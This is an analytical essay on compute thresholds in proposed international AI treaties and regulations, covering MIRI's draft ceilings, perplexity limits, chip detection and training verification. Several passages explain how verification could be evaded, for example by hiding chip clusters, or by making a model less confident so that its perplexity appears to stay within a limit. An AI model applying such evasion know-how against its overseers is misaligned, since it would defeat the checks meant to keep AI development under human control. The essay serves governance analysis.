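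Even when a fixed compute threshold serves only as a screen, it becomes more burdensome as more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Under the European law, each additional model means more work for regulators and developers. If demand for large training runs grew at the same rate under a ban with a fixed ceiling, the ban would block a growing number of projects.

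### When a first filter becomes a ban

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they only decide who gets a closer look. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude measure and argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and less final the requirements attached to it should be. They also say that stricter requirements should, other things being equal, come with a higher threshold. The MIRI draft does the opposite on both counts, banning training above a threshold set at a tenth of the EU's.

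Heim and Koessler allow compute to trigger some precautions without further evidence, such as strong protection against theft, provided that the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless. A ban on training leaves no model to test, so a developer can't get the ban lifted by showing that the model is harmless.

They also defend compute thresholds as fair, because a high threshold spares universities and small companies. By their figures, which assume cheap chip rental, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. At the same rate, a run at the MIRI ceiling would cost about $700,000, and a run at the Monitored Threshold about $7,000. The Monitored Threshold, which requires American and Chinese inspectors to visit in person, would therefore not apply mainly to the richest developers.

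*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds "should not be used as risk acceptance criteria", which determine when a risky activity may go ahead. The MIRI ceiling is somewhat different because it determines when an activity may not go ahead. But MIRI's lower line is the kind of criterion the paper advises against, because it lets anyone train a model below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission, on the assumption that such models are safe.

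The drafters defend counting compute on different grounds from existing laws. Heim and Koessler's rule makes sense if an excessive restriction and a missed danger are roughly comparable mistakes. Scher and colleagues think a missed danger could kill everyone, so they accept many unnecessary prohibitions to avoid one. Someone who shares their estimate of the danger can reasonably accept a crude measure that errs on the strict side, while someone who puts the danger far lower would want proof that a particular model was dangerous before banning it. Most of the dispute over compute as a proxy comes from this disagreement about the danger, and better measurement would not settle it.

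Exemptions bring back some case-by-case review. A developer who needs more than 10^24 FLOP to train a medical model can apply to the technical agency, whose staff can examine the model's purpose, code and data, but not its abilities, since it doesn't exist yet. For a model that only reads scans, the data may be enough, because a network trained only on X-rays is unlikely to learn to write software. For a general-purpose model, the application would have to prove what the model will be able to do, which the drafters themselves say nobody can know in advance. Smaller versions in the monitored range could offer clues, but someone would still have to extrapolate from them.

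Specialised models may also need the carve-outs less than expected. Heim and Koessler report that biological tools such as protein-structure predictors generally use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Most would fall below the ceiling, although many would still need approval. The carve-outs therefore help most with the models least likely to reach the ceiling, and very little with general-purpose chatbots.

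Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, so that each year auditors examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. That suits an agency with limited staff. It would not work for a ban either, because a treaty that prohibited the top 10% every year would ban the largest models regardless of danger, and the threshold would fall as developers stayed below it.

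### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In late 2026 the largest developers began to propose their own limits. In its statement on superintelligence, OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests setting those thresholds using perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of "model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

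Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. An examiner gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

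Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which determines its perplexity. If extra compute lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.7. A perplexity limit would therefore limit loss directly, without relying on the link between compute and loss. It would also account for better methods. If one company needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a perplexity that another reaches with 10^24, a perplexity limit treats their models alike, while a FLOP limit treats them very differently. That would remove much of the weakness that Hooker found in fixed compute thresholds.

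Loss is still only loosely linked to capability, and capability is still only loosely linked to risk. OpenAI calls perplexity an approximation and would not use it alone. It accepts that applying shared standards will take judgement, and it names no perplexity value for any threshold. Two years earlier, Heim and Koessler found that loss-based measures change smoothly and are fairly easy to measure, but may reveal little about a model's effect on the world. They warned that such measures share this weakness with training compute "while concealing this fact". Perplexity also poorly reflects what a model gains from post-training, which can make it much better at carrying out tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

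An inspector with access to a model could measure its perplexity with little compute, by running it once over a secret text. The parties would have to agree on the text and on a common unit, since models divide text into tokens of different lengths. The inspector would also have to check whether the developer had made the model less confident so that it appeared to stay within a capability limit. For example, if the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, a small change to its final step can turn these into 75% and 25%. The model still prefers the same token, but its perplexity on that token rises from 1.11 to 1.33. Someone who holds the parameters can reverse the change. Someone outside the building can count chips but can't measure perplexity.

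A treaty could require developers to measure perplexity at each checkpoint during training and stop the run at an agreed value, which is safer than waiting for the finished model. Developers can also forecast perplexity by training small versions of the model and extrapolating, although a forecast based on one training method may be wrong for another. But a perplexity limit alone would give inspectors no way to find undeclared runs.

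OpenAI's test for moving beyond the first threshold is based on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, rather than on perplexity. It can only be applied to a trained model, which fits the company's aim of continuing to build more capable AI under shared standards. The MIRI drafters want to prevent such a model from being built.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

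Amodei's proposals for American law use compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, to select which models to test. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he would require independent testing of every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

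Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Supporters of a halt reject the comparison. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI, points out that aviation regulators can draw on historical data and known ways that aircraft fail. Advanced AI is new and opaque, and a test can only look for failures that someone has thought of. The proposal therefore sets its threshold on compute, which it calls a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. Amodei himself writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and might then call for more aggressive measures.

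In November 2026, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development as a whole and set speed limits meant to keep AI systems from fully taking over the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement). Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

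Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, partly solve the verification problem. They could run their own tests and would be harder to fool than a regulator who reads a company's report. Anthropic has begun working with some. But they depend on the company for access, and an American evaluator's word would not reassure the Chinese government about an American laboratory. The MIRI draft assumes that the two countries won't trust each other's inspectors, which is one reason it relies on something as easy to count as chips and hours.

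Testing under Amodei's scheme comes after training, and the government's main power is to keep a model off the market. That would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would do less against a model that someone steals before release or that the developer uses for its own research. The speed limits and the pacing could take effect earlier, because they concern how quickly developers move from one model to the next. However, regulators would need a way to measure that speed, and a speed limit delays a given level of capability without ruling it out.

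## How were the MIRI numbers chosen?

Scher and colleagues give reasons for each of the draft's three FLOP thresholds and for its 16-chip line. Some reasons concern danger, such as how much compute a harmful model would need, and others concern enforcement, such as how small a cluster the authorities could find. The table separates the two kinds, and its last column gives a judgement of what mainly determined each number.

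| Number | Claims about danger | Claims about enforcement | What mainly fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody knows where danger begins; this level looks safe with 2025 methods | 16 undeclared chips would need two years to reach it | Caution |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training) | None stated for this level | Nobody can recall published models, but authorities can stop large changes to them | Enforcement explains why there is a limit, but not its level |
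| 10^22 FLOP | Models of this size have seemed innocuous so far | Hobbyists won't cross it by accident | Evidence, which may go out of date |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Runs that fit on so few chips probably pose minimal risk | Few individuals own more, and smaller clusters are too hard to find | Enforcement |

The drafters give no calculation for any of these figures, and they say that a full discussion of where to set the thresholds is outside the scope of their paper. Scholefield and colleagues list earlier treaty proposals with limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

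One of the drafters had already used compute limits for a different purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, surveys ways to check compliance with several possible agreements. It suggests that an ideal agreement might approve AI projects based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Scher and Thiergart thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped for that, so they used limits on pre-training compute as a proxy. They chose their example agreements mainly to show the range of verification methods, not because they thought those agreements were the most desirable.

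### The ceiling of 10^24

Nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. That is a reason to choose a low number, but it would support 10^23 or 10^21 just as well, so it doesn't determine which one.

To choose a specific figure, Scher and colleagues look at DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. They consider these models close to the state of the art in mid-2025. They use the performance of such models to judge how much training compute appears safe with the methods of that time, then set the ceiling slightly below that amount.

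"Slightly lower" is true only of these models, which are unusually efficient and have published parameters. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times the 10^24 ceiling, and it didn't cause a catastrophe either. If the evidence for the ceiling is that no model has caused a catastrophe so far, the same evidence would have justified a much higher limit for 2025 methods, so the lower figure reflects caution.

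The drafters are cautious because they expect a run of 10^24 FLOP to produce a more capable model, "potentially much more" capable, by the time any treaty takes effect, as methods and data improve. They describe the gap between the ceiling and near-frontier models as a buffer against that progress. By their figures, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 times the ceiling. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so the buffer would last about 13 months. If the trend held, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 within the ceiling by January 2026, two months after the draft appeared. The margin before models become dangerous may be much longer, but no one can measure it without knowing how capable a dangerous model would be.

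One reason not to set the ceiling on all training much lower is that it would be harder to enforce. If it were 10^23 FLOP, the largest cluster allowed to go undeclared could pass it in 73 days. To prevent this, the authorities would also have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters and search for even smaller ones.

These considerations leave a wide range. A ceiling of 5 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 would satisfy almost all of them. The drafters probably chose 10^24 partly because it is a round number, like their other two FLOP thresholds.

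### The post-training ceiling of 10^23

Scher and colleagues set a separate post-training limit because they think authorities can prevent large modifications to published models, though not the use of those models. They don't explain why "large" should begin at 10^23.

Compute estimates for two DeepSeek models suggest that a limit of 10^23 FLOP is at least sensible. It would allow V3's ordinary post-training, which took roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, but prohibit the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which took something like 7 × 10^23. The second figure is the difference between rounded estimates of the two models' total training compute, so the true value could easily be half or double that, but either would still be above the limit.

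This is a single pair of examples from one company, and the drafters don't use it to defend their number. It also doesn't show how much someone could improve an older model with better post-training methods while staying under 10^23 FLOP. Of the three FLOP thresholds, this one has the least supporting argument.

### The Monitored Threshold and the 16-chip line

To support the 10^22 FLOP threshold, the drafters can point to the many models already trained with about that much compute, which Scher and colleagues say have so far appeared innocuous. They add that this could change if research continues despite the ban, so the evidence applies only to current methods.

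Their other argument is that hobbyists training small, permitted models won't reach 10^22 FLOP by accident, because that takes about a week on 16 H100s. This is true of people who own their hardware, but someone renting chips could have bought that much computing for about $7,000 at 2024 prices. Under the treaty, large rental companies would operate declared and monitored clusters, so such a customer would probably get caught before finishing, though they might not have known the rule.

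The Monitored Threshold also gives the Coalition Technical Body a range of models to test. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP start to perform like older ones trained with 10^24, the agency learns that methods have improved despite the restrictions and can propose lower thresholds. Setting the Monitored Threshold close to the ceiling would make this range much narrower.

The drafters justify the 10^22 threshold by how long 16 chips would take to reach it, and they justify the 16-chip limit partly by how long such a cluster would take to reach 10^22 and 10^24. Each justification depends on the other number, so both would apply equally well to a limit of 32 chips with thresholds twice as high, which would give exactly the same times.

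Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so the 16-chip limit spares almost all private users. A lower limit would make it harder to consolidate chips into monitored sites. Scher and colleagues expect even the 16-chip limit to be challenging, and say they chose it partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible.

### Finding the chips

The smaller a data centre is, the less confident the drafters are of finding it. There is good evidence that the largest ones can be found. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its public directory of AI data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing power. Its researchers based this on satellite imagery, regulatory filings, and estimates of cooling and chip efficiency, without access to the building.

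Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that. Both have helped write proposals for treaties of this kind, so they have little motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

Larger sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

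Electricity records have the same weakness. A utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load, although bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills can have similar loads. A steady 100-kilowatt load does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The table also shows how many operations a cluster of each size could perform in a year, using the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Under these assumptions, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations a year.

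| H100-equivalents | The drafters' view | Koopmanschap and Barten's view | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | Likely relatively easy | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | No distinctive outward sign | 3.1 × 10^24 |
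| 16 | Challenging | Not assessed | 5.0 × 10^23 |

In a year, a hidden cluster of 100 chips could do about as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training required, and one of 1,000 chips could exceed the estimated training compute for GPT-4. Satellites alone therefore couldn't enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, or even one a hundred times higher.

The evidence for 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from one program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to classify satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result shows detection is possible at that scale but doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and they can't rule out a state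 hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rely partly on mandatory reporting. Owners would have to report every cluster above the threshold, and authorities would check the reports against chip makers' sales records. Governments could also buy chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored facility, and police could pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 chips and not useful at 100, while they rate mandatory reporting as very useful at every size down to 16.

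These methods work less well when the government is hiding the chips than when it wants to find them. Foreign inspectors would then depend on supply records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unexplained, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips or ten thousand clusters of 100.

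New chips are easier to control because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can only shrink. The drafters note that AI chips typically last a few years in use, so there would be fewer hidden chips after a treaty's first few years. But better training methods would let a cheater do more with the chips that remained.

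### Telling training from inference

Once chips are in a declared building, inspectors have to check that the owner is running existing models and not training new ones. Scher and colleagues say that, with the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does.

In training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and must repeatedly combine their results. In the simplest arrangement, each machine training DeepSeek-V3 would send an adjustment for each of the model's 671 billion parameters after every batch of text. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 1.3 terabytes, which takes around seven minutes to send over a 25-gigabit connection. Over 50,000 batches, these exchanges alone would take about 250 days. In inference, only the few machines that hold one copy of the model need fast links with each other, and a thousand-token answer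 sent to the user is a few kilobytes of text.

Inspectors could therefore replace the fast cables between groups of machines with slow ones, so that the data centre could still serve users but couldn't efficiently train a large model. They could also measure power, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the owner's declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider known chips a solvable problem mainly because of this fallback, since inspectors can cut the power to a whole facility from one place.

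The fallback is expensive, and the methods that would avoid it are unfinished. The drafters think that secure controls built into chips are two to five years away, and that owners could exploit weaknesses in present chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, at the single connection that links them. The recording would be raw evidence of how the chips had been used, but someone would still have to check that the owner had described the work correctly and that the work was allowed.

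Slow cables are also a weaker barrier against reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts, a process that looks like inference from outside. New methods of training across slow connections would weaken the barrier further, so Article VIII restricts research into them.

### What inspectors learn along the way

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. He writes that to confirm a run stayed below a limit, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information shows how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security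 work.

Better analysis lets a rival infer more from the same records, including records it stored years earlier. A government that fears this will share less. Its partners are then less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection, which revives the original fear of spying.

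Daley's example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs without banning them. He considers this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful. Under a ban, the cycle would probably be stronger. One missed run could defeat the treaty's purpose, so each side would demand more assurance. Some secrets would lose value, such as a company's plans for its next frontier model, but military and intelligence uses of the same chips would continue. Knowing how to train a powerful model quickly would also remain valuable, since any country that broke the treaty would need that knowledge.

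The low thresholds in the MIRI draft make verification harder and more intrusive. Satellites can monitor a site without anyone entering it, but they can't reliably find clusters of 16 chips, or even much larger ones. Finding small clusters requires sales records, interviews and searches, which reveal more about the inspected country. A threshold of 10,000 chips would require far less of this, but a single undeclared cluster just under that size could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days.

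Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Scher and colleagues include some protections, such as reducing foreign inspectors' physical access to sensitive sites. But Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. That helps the two countries trust the agency's findings, and it also gives other members a strong reason to tell the agency as little as possible.

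Daley also points out that inspection numbers tend to come from politics. In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither figure was based on seismology. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected secret sites) per country per year, and it gives no derivation for that figure either. Each visit also needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil, although a refusal would look suspicious.

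### The precedents from arms control

Scher and colleagues cite older treaties to support their numerical limits. They caution that a precedent shows that states can agree to such a rule, not that it will work in a new field. But the treaties they cite resemble a compute limit less than they might seem to.

The drafters compare a compute ceiling, which would hinder more capable models, to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton cap, which hindered larger warheads. But yield measures the destructive energy a bomb releases, so a 150-kiloton explosion in 1974 was as powerful as one today. The capability of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP depends on the developer's methods and data, and rises as these improve. The 1974 treaty also left smaller weapons legal, and those could still destroy a city, so it only limited how much worse the danger could get. The MIRI ceiling is meant to keep the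 dangerous system from existing at all, which is harder.

The MIRI drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a ceiling below what countries already have. It limited the displacement of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The drafters also cite the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Both treaties removed existing weapons, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid training new models above its ceiling but leave existing ones in use.

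Displacement resembles compute more closely than yield does, because it measures a ship's size, not its fighting power. A designer could fit better guns, engines or armour within the same tonnage, just as a developer can get more from the same FLOP, so capability can grow under either limit. But the naval limits had an advantage for enforcement. An oversized battleship takes years to build and stays oversized, whereas a training run may take days and produces only a file. Daley similarly argues that a system which detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

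An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, rejects the analogy altogether. It objects to treating AI as a class of weapons suited to "count-and-cap" verification. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, for which countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a stronger argument that a limit would be burdensome than that it couldn't be verified. Compute is one of the inputs the analysis lists, and chips can be counted. But a cap on training, unlike a cap on warheads, would also restrict businesses, hospitals and universities, which is why the draft needs carve-outs.

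The 1963 test ban is the most instructive precedent for the 16-chip line. Its negotiators could not agree on how to verify underground tests, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground testing continued, and a 1974 treaty capped the size of those tests. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty to justify bringing clusters under monitoring in stages. Unlike its negotiators, they cover clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips even though they doubt that they can find them all. They include these clusters because one with 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in 12 days.

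## What limits do other proposals set, and why do they differ?

A treaty text from November 2023 set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP before the MIRI draft did. Other proposals set limits of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP, limit chips instead of operations, or call for a ban without giving a number. The figures are hard to compare directly because the consequences of exceeding them differ so much. At 10^24 FLOP, one proposal outlaws even possessing the model, while another only calls for governments to regulate its developer.

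### Two ceilings from 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, called for a compute ceiling in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023). He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and the chip clusters used for them, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower that cap over the following years as algorithms became more efficient. He gave no figure, perhaps because he expected the technology to kill everyone in any case and cared more that the ceiling keep falling.

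Yudkowsky considered one exception, for systems trained only to solve biology problems, without internet text, and not to the point where they start to talk or plan. He would have dropped it at once if it complicated the ban. The MIRI draft allows more, with exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars.

Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) put a compute ceiling into treaty articles. The treaty sets a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a Danger Threshold of 10^21. Between the two, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues' list of earlier limits gives 10^21 as the figure for this treaty, but regulation only starts there, and training is legal up to 10^24.

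The lower threshold would affect far more people than the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, one H100, which costs roughly $31,000, performs 10^21 operations in about twelve days. A hobbyist with a single chip could therefore have to arrange audits. In return, governments would see smaller projects earlier.

Miotti also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which opens a loophole. Under a literal reading, a run in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic contains no FLOP. If a 16-bit operation counts as half a FLOP, the ceiling for 16-bit training is 2 × 10^24 operations. The MIRI draft closes the loophole by counting a run both ways and using the higher figure.

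Miotti's treaty differs most from the MIRI draft in its treatment of existing models. It prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP, which would have outlawed GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10^25, and every downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3. Banning possession also prevents anyone from legally improving these models, so the treaty needs no separate ceiling for post-training. But governments can't recall published parameters, which is why the MIRI draft limits only large changes to old models.

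Besides setting a compute ceiling, the treaty bans AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, regardless of how much compute is used to train it. This definition is much easier to meet than the MIRI draft's test of whether a system could destroy humanity. By 2026, a lawyer could reasonably have argued that several chatbots already on sale met the treaty's definition.

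Miotti expects the compute thresholds to need lowering as methods improve and would have member states review them at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as the MIRI drafters estimate, then a year after a ceiling is set, developers could train a model under it that would originally have needed three times as much compute. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The MIRI draft comes closer to this pace because its Director-General can change a threshold immediately, with the change lasting thirty days.

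### May anyone train above the line?

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), published a month before the treaty text, proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for everyone except a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which could train larger models in closed facilities on an isolated network. The paper's only reason for the figure is that it is "around the size of ChatGPT". The ceiling would therefore freeze models at roughly that size, and is not based on an estimate of where danger begins.

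If a ban stops everyone from training powerful models, researchers can't study how to control them, and the ban may never end. The laboratory is meant to solve this problem. MAGIC's staff would develop tests and safeguards without commercial pressure to race, and could build more powerful systems once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe.

An exempt laboratory is also the most likely place for the accident the treaty exists to prevent, and a stolen copy of its work would be more dangerous than anything legally available outside. The argument for MAGIC therefore depends on its scientists being able to tell whether their next step is safe. Miotti gives reasons to doubt this in the same paper, arguing that tests can't cover every dangerous scenario and that nobody has safeguards for human-level AI. The later treaty text is more cautious. It gives a planned agency the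 job of researching very powerful systems but doesn't exempt it from the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. The agency may lift the ban only on compelling evidence of safety.

Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, allows only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and prohibits even the laboratory from going above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper limit is just above the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The 250-fold range between the limits would let the laboratory study models of the kind already in use in 2023, but not much beyond them.

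Another proposal in the same review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, also reserves the riskiest permitted work for an international laboratory and prohibits anything riskier. Its thresholds are levels of risk, "tolerable" and "unacceptable", instead of numbers of operations. These thresholds would not go out of date as algorithms improve, but states would have to agree on how risky a model is before anyone has trained it.

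### When compute only calls in the auditors

Some proposals use compute as Heim and Koessler recommend, to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Robert Trager and others suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as the two bans, for a system that certifies countries. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an international organisation would check whether each state enforces common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This penalty is milder than the sabotage and military strikes in the MIRI draft, and it would do little against a government that wants a powerful model for its own use, not to sell.

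The campaign group PauseAI proposed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in 2024. It also considers a model's number of parameters and whether developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The capability criterion could catch a small but unusually good model that a FLOP limit would miss. PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that this criterion may be hard to enforce.

The parameter count adds less because it rises and falls with training compute and overstates the size of mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and two others, favors compute over parameters because compute is easier to monitor.

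Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require three audits when training exceeds a compute threshold. These would cover the model, the developer's information security, and the developer's governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the audits revealed unacceptable risks.

The three audits partly cover each other's gaps. If tests of a model miss a dangerous ability, a security audit still lowers the chance that a thief gets the parameters and strips out the safety training. A governance audit can examine how a company assesses risks and whether its staff take them seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly reviews documents and interviews employees at nuclear plants.

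The audits also depend on access. In the lightest tests, auditors see only the model's answers, as an ordinary user would. For the most serious risks, Merlin Stein and others, whose work the review draws on, recommend government auditors with security clearances who can examine the model's parameters and retrain it. Few governments will let foreign officials do that, so an institute would probably test only models developed in its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, China had no such official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. For the United States and China to accept each other's test results, they would need much more trust than the MIRI draft assumes, because that draft places inspectors from both countries at every monitored run.

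An audit also needs a rule for cases of doubt. Miotti would require developers to supply affirmative evidence that a model keeps the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. He objects to company policies that allow scaling until auditors find a dangerous ability, because they may find it too late. Yet Scholefield and colleagues point out that he accepts developers can't in practice show how a system reaches its conclusions, so regulators may have to rely on broader risk assessments. A regulator who insisted on the strict standard would approve nothing, and the audit threshold would become a ban on any training above it.

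### Using tests to move the line

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a worldwide pause button, uses compute and tests in the opposite order from the Conditional Treaty. Crossing the compute threshold triggers the pause, and tests are used only to adjust the threshold. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, regulators lower the threshold. For example, if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and a new model matched older 10^25 FLOP models with a fifth of the compute, the threshold would fall to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

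This avoids one of the main weaknesses of testing, the need to recognise a dangerous ability. Regulators only need to measure whether methods have improved, and a broad set of ordinary tests can show that. But this approach corrects the threshold only after someone has trained the more efficient model, and it doesn't establish where the threshold should start. The proposal recommends a substantial safety margin but gives no starting figure of its own. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as typical of other regulatory proposals, along with a limit of 10^20 operations a second on the speed of a cluster.

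A limit on computing speed guarantees inspectors a minimum time in which to notice a training run, and they can check it by counting chips before any training starts. It doesn't cap the total, because a developer could stay within the speed limit and pass any total by training for longer. For example, a speed of 10^20 half-precision operations a second is the peak of about 101,000 H100s, and a cluster that sustained it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours.

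*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes building limits into hardware. Chips could carry a tamper-proof cap on FLOP, need a new licence to keep working, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside a fixed group. Such chips would stop a prohibited run on their own, but according to the proposal, not all of these mechanisms are ready to use. Built-in limits also wouldn't restrict the unmodified chips that already exist.

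### Limiting chips instead of operations

Several of Yudkowsky's later proposals concern chips directly. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and its companion page, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, proposes preventing the creation of more and better AI chips. It argues that states could identify and monitor all the relevant facilities with minimal effect on consumer hardware. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* identifies the same weak points in the supply chain and adds that ASML's most advanced machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

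A 2026 forum post, *We need a hardware moratorium now*, gives another reason to restrict chips. It argues that even perfect safety work at the leading companies gains a few months to a couple of years before openly published models match theirs. After that, anyone can run a comparable model without the company's safeguards. Rules for individual companies can't prevent this, but a shortage of chips slows every developer at once.

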